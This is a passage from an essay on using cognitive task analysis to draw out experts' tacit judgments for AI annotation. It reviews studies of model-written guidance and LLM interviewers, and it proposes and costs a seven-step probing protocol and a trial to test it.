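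The eight-step guidance improved on Bridge mostly in tone. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.45 points higher for caring and 0.12 higher for sounding human than they did with Bridge. The 0.17-point gain in usefulness was not statistically significant. Among novices, the gap in caring shrank by 0.82 points more than with Bridge, and usefulness did not differ significantly.

One reason may be that, under the eight steps, the tutor begins by acknowledging the child's effort. About 60% of the novices' replies under this guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The tutoring service's own novices already used such phrases, which is how Wang and colleagues found the mistakes.

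GPT-4o had still found a real pattern in the conversations. The expert teachers often began with "Great try!" themselves, but Bridge lists encouragement only as one option among many, not as a separate step. The teachers may have thought it too obvious to list as a decision. If so, the model recovered something that experts do but leave out when they describe their work, although learning to do it doesn't take years of teaching.

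The form of the guidance also favoured the model. Bridge's version was a list of options without definitions or examples, and a novice who reads "Determine the strategy" still has to work out which strategy to use. The eight-step version gave direct instructions. In the original Bridge trial, an expert or the model chose from the options for each conversation before the model replied, but Cho and colleagues supplied only the list.

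Their own results suggest that the form of the guidance matters a good deal. When GPT-4o had to condense what it learned from the same conversations into three steps, its guidance was not significantly better than Bridge in either study, and the novices' gaps were almost identical. The eight-step guidance may have done better partly because it was longer and easier to follow.

General advice also did surprisingly well. Cho and colleagues tested tips from a college's training page for tutors, such as "Show you care," none of which mention mathematics. Replies based on these tips scored about the same overall as those based on the eight steps. The tips scored higher on caring, but the eight steps scored 0.40 points higher on usefulness. That difference is the best evidence that GPT-4o learned something about teaching mathematics from the conversations. When the researchers let it search all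 420 training conversations instead of reading 320, its guidance also scored higher than the tips overall.

None of this tests whether the guidance explains how the experts think, because instructions can improve someone's replies without doing that. A more relevant test would be predicting held-out decisions, which is possible with the Bridge data because they include the decisions teachers made in each conversation. If the eight steps explain the teachers better than Bridge does, they should also help a model predict those decisions better.

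A model can turn a few hundred examples of experts' work into guidance about as good as a short summary of interviews, and sometimes better. A developer could try this with answers a physician has corrected before paying for an interview. With enough of them, the model might infer that she wants a kidney test whenever certain drugs appear together. But it could learn only from what her corrections contained, and a corrected answer that recommends another antibiotic would not show that she had considered a three-day course.

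The comparison also doesn't show what a model could do with full interviews, because Bridge is only a brief summary of months of discussion. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes a system that would keep more of the material. It would record CTA interviews and think-aloud sessions with engineers in the energy industry, then use a language model to extract details such as decision criteria and signs of an anomaly. The engineers would check these details, and another model could then look them up to answer a colleague's question. The system is only a design, and its accuracy figures are targets.

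### Talking compared with writing

Zou and Xu (2026) come closer to testing the interview itself in *BC Protocol*. They wanted samples of expert reasoning for training language models, and compared what an expert said with what the same expert wrote. Xu, whose field is fiction, was the expert, and Zou was the elicitor.

The two discussed 20 creative decisions, mostly about detective and mystery stories. They transcribed the conversations and removed small talk and minor follow-up questions, but kept Xu's hesitations and changes of mind. Xu also wrote about the same topics alone. Three language models then scored all 40 samples from 1 to 5 without information about how each was produced.

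| Quality | Dialogue | Solo writing | Judges' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 | −0.06 |
| Information density | 3.02 | 4.07 | −0.14 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 | −0.01 |
| Unstated premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactuals explored | 1.50 | 1.20 | −0.03 |

Only the differences in naturalness and information density were statistically significant. The figures for the judges' agreement are corrected for chance.

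Every dialogue sample scored higher for naturalness than every written one, but this mostly shows that the dialogue samples began as speech. The judges' instructions defined naturalness as signs of trial and error, hesitation and self-correction. These are common in speech, but people tend to remove them when they write, and the dialogues were deliberately edited to keep the hesitations.

The difference in naturalness doesn't show that Zou's questions helped. Much of it might have disappeared if Xu had dictated the solo samples instead of writing them. Zou and Xu say that an expert talking alone into a recorder would preserve more false starts than one who writes, but they didn't test this.

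Solo writing scored higher than the dialogue on information density, which measures how much independent reasoning a sample contains for its length. Zou and Xu expected this and argue that Xu's writing packs finished conclusions into technical terms, while the dialogue shows how Xu reached them. The dialogue could therefore be valuable to a developer who wants a model to reason as an expert does. A longer dialogue could also contain more reasoning in total, even if it had less in each sentence.

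### Why unstated premises matter most

The score for unstated premises comes closest to measuring how well an elicitor does its job. It measures whether a sample spells out what experts usually take as self-evident, which includes much of the tacit judgment an interview could hope to recover. The physician's account might score well for naturalness because it is full of pauses and second thoughts, but never mention a premise the model needs, that a man on those two drugs should have a recent kidney test.

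On this measure, the trial found no sign of a difference between the dialogue and the solo writing, though with only 20 samples of each kind, it could have missed a modest one.

Zou and Xu suggest several explanations, one of which is that the judges gave credit for jargon. If Xu wrote "narrative load-bearing wall", a judge might have counted the premise as explicit, even though a reader would still need to know what the phrase meant. This seems plausible, and human judges could check it if they had to restate each premise in plain words.

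Another possibility is that Xu is unusually good at explaining things alone. This also seems likely, because Xu helped design the protocol and knew exactly what the samples were meant to contain. A typical annotator would be less aware of what was missing, so an elicitor might help them more. But if so, an expert who knows what to include doesn't need an elicitor, and good instructions might teach other experts what to include.

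Their last explanation is that neither of them had trained in the more demanding kinds of questioning, and they predict that trained pairs would do better on unstated premises. That prediction is testable, but it doesn't fit easily with the rest of their argument, that firms should concentrate on finding people who question well by instinct.

The trial has other weaknesses. It involved only one pair, and both participants had an interest in the outcome. Xu also covered every topic twice, so the first version could have improved the second. A fairer test would give each expert half the topics to discuss and half to write about.

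The judges' agreement figures are another problem. Zou and Xu say the figure for naturalness is misleadingly low because the scores within each group hardly varied, and that all three judges clearly preferred the dialogue. But if every judge gave the dialogues about 5 and the written samples about 1, agreement across all 40 samples should have been close to perfect. Zou and Xu may have calculated agreement separately for each group, or made a mistake. Until that is clear, even the 0.38 for unstated premises is hard to interpret, and it would be low in any case.

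Zou and Xu also did not train a model on the samples, so it is unknown whether the dialogue's hesitations would help one. The hesitations might even do some harm. Zou and Xu mention that in early work for a companion paper, small models trained on about a hundred dialogue samples kept writing dialogue when asked for ordinary prose. They suggest mixing in rewritten versions of each sample, which would edit out some of the naturalness that the protocol was designed to capture.

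### Choosing the elicitor instead of writing a script

Most CTA methods are meant to improve interviews through better questions. Zou and Xu think it is better to choose the right interviewer. They argue that drawing out tacit knowledge is a tacit skill, so nobody can write it down as a procedure, and a script would only get in a skilled interviewer's way.

They list six qualities to look for and treat two as essential. Both people must care more about finding the truth than about looking clever, and the elicitor must notice when an explanation sounds complete but skips a step. The other four concern how well the two people suit each other. For example, the elicitor should know enough to follow the expert but not so much that they share all the expert's assumptions. An elicitor who has never heard of potassium couldn't follow the physician, while another physician might not think to ask why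 the kidney test matters.

They also let the elicitor decide when a topic is finished. This is sensible because experts tend to stop as soon as a judgment seems obvious, which may be exactly where the missing premise is. A firm could adopt this rule with or without a script.

In their strongest probe, the elicitor changes something the expert has assumed without saying so and asks what would follow. The elicitor might ask the physician, "What if he'd had a normal kidney test yesterday?" The elicitor can also suggest a wrong conclusion for the expert to correct, such as, "So then trimethoprim would be fine?" Her reply might show how much of her objection depended on the missing test and how much on the drugs themselves. A suggested conclusion is also a leading question, though. Zou and Xu advise waiting for a natural pause and asking at most one such question about each piece of reasoning.

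The CDM's last pass uses similar questions, and CTA guides have long included them in prepared lists. Zou and Xu are right that skill matters, because an elicitor can't learn from a list which assumption to change. But a list can still be useful to a skilled elicitor, as a checklist is to a skilled surgeon. The ACTA trial gives Zou and Xu's view some indirect support, because training in the method made little difference to the students' results. The study of 102 anesthesiologists is evidence against it, because standardised questions still revealed differences between them.

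Zou and Xu's trial can't settle the matter, because it had one elicitor and no scripted interviews. They also have no test for the six qualities, so a firm would need someone experienced in the method to choose its elicitors. Their results suggest that a script might at least help by reminding elicitors to ask "What if?" The dialogue samples averaged only 1.50 out of 5 for counterfactuals, which Zou and Xu attribute partly to how rarely such probing happened even in their own conversations.

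## How could paid annotation use these interviews, and at what cost?

A firm can start by asking a few fixed questions of the experts whose critiques seem worth expanding, without first settling whether a good interview depends more on the script or on a gifted elicitor. It can find out later whether the questions work better when asked by a person or on a form. The protocol below takes its steps from the CDM, the knowledge audit and the simulation interview. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

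### Seven steps

1. Choose cases where the verdict is hard. The clearest sign is that two experts gave different verdicts on the same answer. An unusually long reading time is another. The firm should also include a few routine cases at random, because an expert who gets questions only after a disagreement will soon take them as a hint that she was wrong.

2. Record the verdict before asking anything else, and lock it. If the expert later changes her mind, keep both verdicts. She shouldn't know in advance which cases will lead to further questions.

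3. Take an unprompted critique, in the usual box and the usual time. Nothing it contains counts as a gain from the interview.

4. Ask the expert to mark the passages that mattered, in the question as well as the answer, and any place where something should have been. This gives the elicitor something to point at without suggesting a cue.

5. Ask four probes. What did you notice before you decided? What, if anything, did you expect to find that wasn't there? What would a novice accept in this answer? What would have to change for you to reverse your verdict? The last two come last because imagining another reader or case could colour her memory of the real one.

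6. Turn the replies into a critique, in the expert's own words where possible, and tag each sentence with the question that produced it.

7. Have the expert strike whatever is not hers. She then labels each remaining addition as something she noticed before the verdict or something she thought of later.

Later thoughts can stay in the critique if they are labeled as later thoughts. Accurate labels depend on the expert's memory and patience. A firm could check her patience by occasionally planting a false sentence in the write-up to see whether she strikes it.

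### A programmer reviews some code

In an invented case, a programmer at a small online shop tells a model that calls to the payment service "sometimes time out when we charge a card" and asks how to make them more reliable. The model suggests trying each call up to three times, with a longer wait before each retry, and supplies code that runs. A specialist in payment systems marks the answer as unsafe and writes, "This could charge a customer twice. Don't retry payments this way."

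She then marks "time out" in the question and the retry loop in the code, and an elicitor asks the four probes. The write-up might look like this.

| Sentence in the write-up | Where it came from | The expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| This could charge a customer twice. | Unprompted critique | Noticed before the verdict |
| Don't retry payments this way. | Unprompted critique | Part of the verdict |
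| A time-out means only that the shop stopped waiting, so the first charge may have gone through. | Cue probe | Noticed before the verdict |
| The code sends no idempotency key, a unique label that lets the payment service recognise a repeated request. | Missing-item probe | Noticed before the verdict |
| A novice would probably like the growing waits, which are good practice when a program is only fetching information. | Novice probe | Thought of later |
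| The answer would be acceptable if every attempt carried the same key and the payment service honoured it. | Reversal probe | Thought of later |
| The waits between attempts are too short. | Added by the elicitor | Struck |

The interview produced two confirmed cues, meaning cues or anomalies that the expert left out of her unprompted critique but says she noticed before her verdict. The replies to the last two probes don't count towards that total, but the reversal probe may have produced the most useful sentence in the table. A model could easily learn from the original critique never to retry a payment, which is wrong because retrying with a key is normal practice.

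The elicitor added the struck sentence because short waits are a common fault in code of this kind. Another programmer might have found it sensible and left it in, so the expert herself has to decide what to strike.

### Minutes, people and money

Published pay rates for expert annotation vary widely, even among research projects. *MRMR* (2025), which describes a test of searching for expert-level material, gives a base rate of $7 an hour. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) reports that a project on false statements in medical text paid medical students and medical experts at rates above $18. *MedFabric* (2026) reports a rate of $50 an hour for three people with biomedical training. Firms that sell to AI laboratories may well pay senior specialists more than any of these rates.

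*MRMR* also reports that annotating one question took ten minutes on average, and that a second person needed four minutes to validate it. Those annotators were not writing critiques, but ten minutes seems a fair guess for reading an answer, judging it and writing two sentences. The other times in the table are estimates that a firm would have to replace with its own figures.

| | Ordinary critique | Written probes | Live elicitor | Model as elicitor |
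|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's verdict and first critique | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| Expert's marking, replies and corrections | – | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Elicitor's or checker's time | – | – | 25 min | 5 min |
| People | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2, one of them briefly |
| Pay at $18 an hour | $3.00 | $7.50 | $15.00 | $9.00 |
| Pay at $50 an hour | $8.33 | $20.83 | $41.67 | $25.00 |
| Critiques for $10,000, at $50 an hour | 1,200 | 480 | 240 | 400 |

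With written probes, the expert turns her own replies into a critique. A live elicitor spends about half of the 25 minutes interviewing her and half on the write-up. The last column assumes that a model does both jobs and a person checks its write-up against the transcript. The figures leave out recruitment, training, software and computing.

The interview itself could go faster. Zou and Xu report getting 10 to 20 samples from an hour of dialogue, or three to six minutes per sample, excluding editing.

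The cost of what the interview adds is then:

Cost per confirmed cue = extra pay ÷ new cues the expert confirms

At $50 an hour, the extra pay per case is $12.50 for written probes, $33.33 for a live elicitor and $16.67 for a model. If each method produced two confirmed cues per case, as in the invented example, a cue would cost $6.25, $16.67 or $8.33, respectively.

A live elicitor would presumably find more cues than a form, but these averages can hide what the additional cues cost. Suppose written probes produce two cues and a live interview produces three. The live interview then averages $11.11 per cue, but the firm pays an extra $20.83 for the third cue. The live elicitor would have to find more than five cues to match the form's cost per cue.

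Live interviews compare better with written probes when the expert's time is expensive. If she earns $150 an hour and the elicitor still earns $50, written probes add $37.50 in pay and a live interview adds $58.33. To match the form's cost per cue, the elicitor now needs to find only about three cues for every two found with the form. A firm should therefore save its elicitors for its best-paid experts.

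Choosing the cases can cost as much as questioning the expert. A second expert who spends four minutes on an answer costs $3.33 at $50 an hour. If the two experts disagree on one answer in five, and the firm selects those answers as its cases, it spends $16.67 on second opinions per case. A project that already collects several verdicts on each answer avoids this expense.

A developer would probably look first at the last row of the table. Li and colleagues' judge models kept improving as the number of human critiques rose, so for the interviews to be worthwhile, 240 detailed critiques would have to be better training material than 1,200 ordinary ones.

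### A form, a person or a model

A human interviewer can recognize that an answer like "the code looked wrong" needs a follow-up question, which a form can't do. A model could in principle do this too, for much less money, but the evidence that a model's follow-up questions draw out richer answers is weak.

In *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models*, Cuevas, Scurrell and colleagues (2023) had a chatbot interview 399 employees of a technology company about the values AI systems should follow. One version of the chatbot always followed up with "Can you elaborate?" and a request for an example. The other two used GPT-3.5-turbo to write follow-ups based on each reply, and one of them also ended with a summary for the person to confirm or dispute. The interviews averaged about 13.5 minutes and 250 words.

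The researchers scored 39 of the interviews in detail, divided into 117 segments. Most segments were relevant (87%) and clear (82%), but only 32% gave the person's reason for a belief and only 22% contained a concrete example. The model's tailored questions did no better on these measures than the two stock ones, and people didn't write more in reply to them. But people enjoyed the experience more with the tailored questions, rating it 6.7 or 7.1 on an 11-point scale, compared with 5.2 for the stock questions.

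The study scored only 13 interviews from each version, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The chatbot also tended to ask for generalities, such as how AI could "better promote human autonomy". Questions should be easier to keep specific in annotation, because the annotator has a particular answer on her screen. The chatbot also sometimes agreed with people before asking its next question. That would do more damage than general questions, because an expert who hears "I completely agree" learns which answers get approval.

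In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text-chat interview about asking for academic help, led by either a small open model or one of two people with some training. The median interview took about 28 minutes in both groups.

| | Model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters written by the student | 3,244 | 1,968 |
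| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped questions | 5 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

The model collected 65% more text than the human interviewers, mainly because it took about 3 seconds to produce a question and they took 39. The researchers also limited it to 44 questions, and it reached that limit in seven interviews. They found no reliable difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was too small to rule out an advantage of up to about 0.7 points for the human interviewers. The study also put the human interviewers at a disadvantage, since most people can ask a question aloud in much less than 39 seconds.

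The skipped questions may matter more for paid work than the extra text does. Guven and colleagues suggest that participants may have skipped questions because refusing a machine feels less awkward than refusing a person, or because the model's persistent probing became repetitive. Paid experts who want to finish a batch have another reason to skip questions.

A model can at least adapt its questions to the person answering them. In *Evidence-Traceable Dynamic Interviewer Architecture for Expertise-Adaptive Qualitative Interviews Using Local LLMs*, Adeseye, Isoaho and colleagues (2026) had a small model interview 246 people about their use of language models at work. The model estimated each person's expertise from their replies, and matched the person's own estimate in 78.9% of cases. It then asked experts harder questions, with an average complexity of 3.56 out of 4, compared with 1.42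 for novices.

For critiques, this could be the wrong adaptation. The hardest questions asked people to compare, evaluate or justify. An expert will answer these fluently whether or not her answer describes how she made her own judgment. "What were you looking at?" would score low for complexity, but it is often the better question. Adeseye and colleagues measured whether the questions suited people and whether people liked them, not how much knowledge the questions drew out.

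All these interviewing models were much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, so a current model would probably ask better questions. But weak models may not be the only problem. *From Chat to Interview* (2026), on finding out what people need from software, notes that models left to chat freely often ask generic questions and miss unstated requirements. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) found that a model's prepared questions were broadly comparable to a person's, but one generic question about potential partners missed something an expert would naturally have included. A specialist should therefore write or review the probes, even if a model asks them.

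A model could also assist a human interviewer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Power of AI in Qualitative Research*, had 17 people lead an interview while a co-interviewer read out questions written by GPT-4o, without telling them where the questions came from. Most found the questions useful, often because they followed up on a point the lead interviewer had missed. One participant already had her next question in mind when the co-interviewer interrupted. The interviewee was a researcher playing a part, so the study can't show whether the questions would have drawn more information from a real interviewee.

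On this evidence, it makes sense to start with written probes. A form also makes it easy to see which question produced which reply, whereas someone has to work that out afterwards from a free conversation. The firm could let a model ask one follow-up when a reply is vague, and bring in a person when two experts still disagree and neither has explained why.

### From transcript to critique

Writing up CTA interviews takes more of an analyst's time than most descriptions of the method suggest, and researchers have tried to automate it. In *Eliciting Knowledge from Experts: Automatic Transcript Parsing for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2019) took interview transcripts and the step-by-step procedures that analysts had written from them, and matched each phrase in a procedure to the words it summarised in the transcript. They used these matches to train one model to find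 such words in a transcript and another to classify how two steps were related.

On 138 phrases that people had matched by hand, the best automatic method found the right words 47.1% of the time. The best model for finding words that described a step reached 38.18% word-level accuracy. The best model for relations scored 74.4 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and completeness, but it only had to classify whether one step followed another, depended on it, or neither.

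These results are from 2019, and a current language model would very likely beat them. They also concern procedures and don't show whether a program can find a cue. In the original procedures, the analysts noted which lines of the transcript each entry came from. This is worth copying, because the same references in a critique would let an expert or a checker trace any sentence back to what the expert said.

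Current models write fluent summaries, which makes their mistakes harder to spot. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that such summaries can omit, rearrange or alter details. It also advises against relying only on model-led interviews when a study needs detailed discussion of code, diagrams or similar material. That advice applies to critiques, which discuss such material in detail.

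Johnson (2025), in *Cognitive Task Analysis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study by van den Bent and colleagues in which interviews about transport tasks took 10 minutes when a model led them and 35 minutes when a person did. The results of the model-led interviews lacked 20 to 30% of the concepts found in the results of the human-led ones, and the expert had never mentioned 19 to 32% of the generated content.

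These figures are second-hand, and Johnson's review needs to be read with care, since it cites a 2013 meta-analysis of training to support a claim about AI tools. If the figures are roughly right, the model still collected more than twice as many concepts per minute as the human interviewers. But a firm that skipped the striking step would pay for critiques in which perhaps a quarter of the content came from the model.

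### What paid work changes

Unlike the experts in most CTA studies, an annotator may have reasons to hurry, depending on how the firm pays her and checks her work.

Suppose a firm pays an expert $8.33 per critique, which comes to $50 an hour if each one takes ten minutes. If the firm adds 15 minutes of probes to each critique without raising the price, her pay falls to $20 an hour. She can restore it by answering "nothing" to every probe. Paying for each new cue she reports would be worse, because anyone can think of something an answer failed to mention. The safest arrangement is probably a fixed payment for the interview, whatever she reports.

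Hourly pay removes the reason to rush, but a strict time limit can bring it back. Fatigue is also a concern. *MRMR* recommended that its annotators do no more than ten questions a day, and an expert answering probes might need a lower limit. A firm with a delivery date may find a daily limit hard to keep.

Quality checks can distort critiques too. If the checkers, whether people or models, prefer long critiques, every probed critique will pass, including those with nothing new in them, and experts will learn to write at length without any interview. Short limits also do harm. Zou and Xu describe fiction annotators who had to keep an outline under 350 characters and did it by merging actions and dropping the links between causes and effects. They also describe workers who went through repeated rejections and revisions, and whose own writing got worse within months. These accounts come from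 industry interviews and unnamed practitioners, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Checking critiques by agreement is particularly risky for this protocol because it deliberately selects cases on which experts differ. A checker who treats the majority verdict as correct would reject the minority's critiques, which might contain the cue that everyone else missed. It would be better to check whether each critique matches the transcript and whether its factual claims are true.

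Even a well-paid expert may not want to answer, because a good interview gives the firm the rule behind her judgment rather than just one verdict, and that rule may be what her clients pay her for. Rutgers reports that Wolfe and Dangol's study raises the question of who owns expertise once firms have collected it. They use the term "cheap" expertise for knowledge or ability that AI can reproduce at low cost. Dangol says the firms' vision of expert work "looks precarious" and resembles the experience of lower-paid gig workers.

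Experts clearly have an incentive to hold things back, though the study doesn't show that they do. The payments specialist could truthfully write that the code might charge a customer twice and leave out the three other faults she always looks for. No probe would let an interviewer tell whether an expert has nothing to add or would rather not say.

A firm could make the exchange fairer by paying more for interviews than for verdicts, saying exactly what it will do with the recordings, and letting experts decline individual questions without losing pay. Giving experts a share of later revenue would address the worry more directly, but it would be hard to work out how much one critique had contributed to a model. Experts may also have a duty to keep other people's information confidential. A lawyer who explains that a contract reminds her of an earlier dispute could reveal a client's business,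 so the firm should tell her to leave such cases out. Guven and colleagues ran their interviewing model on their own machines partly to keep transcripts away from outside companies, but that won't reassure an expert whose transcript is for sale.

### An experiment that could decide it

A trial that gives probed and unprobed critiques equal time could use 24 experts in one field and 36 model answers that are difficult to judge. Each expert would give a verdict and write an unprompted critique of every answer. She would then spend 15 more minutes on it in one of these ways:

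- with equal time, she adds whatever she likes;
- with generic prompts, she answers "Can you elaborate?" and "Can you give an example?";
- with CTA probes, she marks the passages that mattered and answers the four questions in the protocol.

Each expert would annotate 12 answers in each condition, and the researchers would rotate the conditions so that every answer appeared eight times in each. All the experts would type into the same form, so an interviewer's skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The trial would take 360 hours of the experts' time, which would cost $18,000 at $50 an hour.

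Once an expert has answered the probes in an interview, she may start answering them without being asked. The researchers should therefore have each expert finish one condition before starting the next, vary the order between experts, and analyse the first condition separately. They could also test whether an expert's unprompted critiques improve after she has answered the probes. If they do, a firm might need to interview each expert only a few times.

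The first measure would be the number of confirmed cues. Judges who don't know the condition would list the additions, and the expert would mark the ones she had noticed before her verdict. The list she sees should include a few decoys, such as plausible points from other experts' critiques, to show how readily she claims ideas that aren't hers. People should do the coding, or at least check it. In Cuevas and colleagues' study, the best chance-corrected agreement between a GPT model and the human coders on whether a reply gave a reason was only 0.10. Newer models may do better.

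The second measure would be a held-out prediction test on 20 new answers on which the experts disagree. At four minutes per verdict, this would add $1,600. Half of the new answers should come in pairs that differ in a single cue. These would take little time to prepare, since Zou and Xu cite four to five minutes for rewriting a text by hand in this way. As a further baseline, a model could infer each expert's reasons from her verdicts and corrected answers alone, much as Cho and colleagues did with teachers.

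If the probes produced more confirmed cues than the same amount of time without them, but no better predictions, the model might already have taken those cues into account, or the cues might have had little effect on the verdict. If generic prompts did as well as the probes on both measures, a firm could use two stock questions instead of CTA.

The third measure, the effect on a trained model, should wait until the probes have passed the other two. The trial would yield 288 critiques per condition, far fewer than the 12,000 that Li and colleagues used. A larger study would train identical models on critiques from each condition and repeat each training run several times.

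It should also compare models trained on sets of critiques that cost the same. At the rates in the table, the same budget buys either 480 critiques with written probes or 1,200 without. If the 1,200 train the better model, a developer should buy those, even if the 480 contain much more of the experts' thinking.
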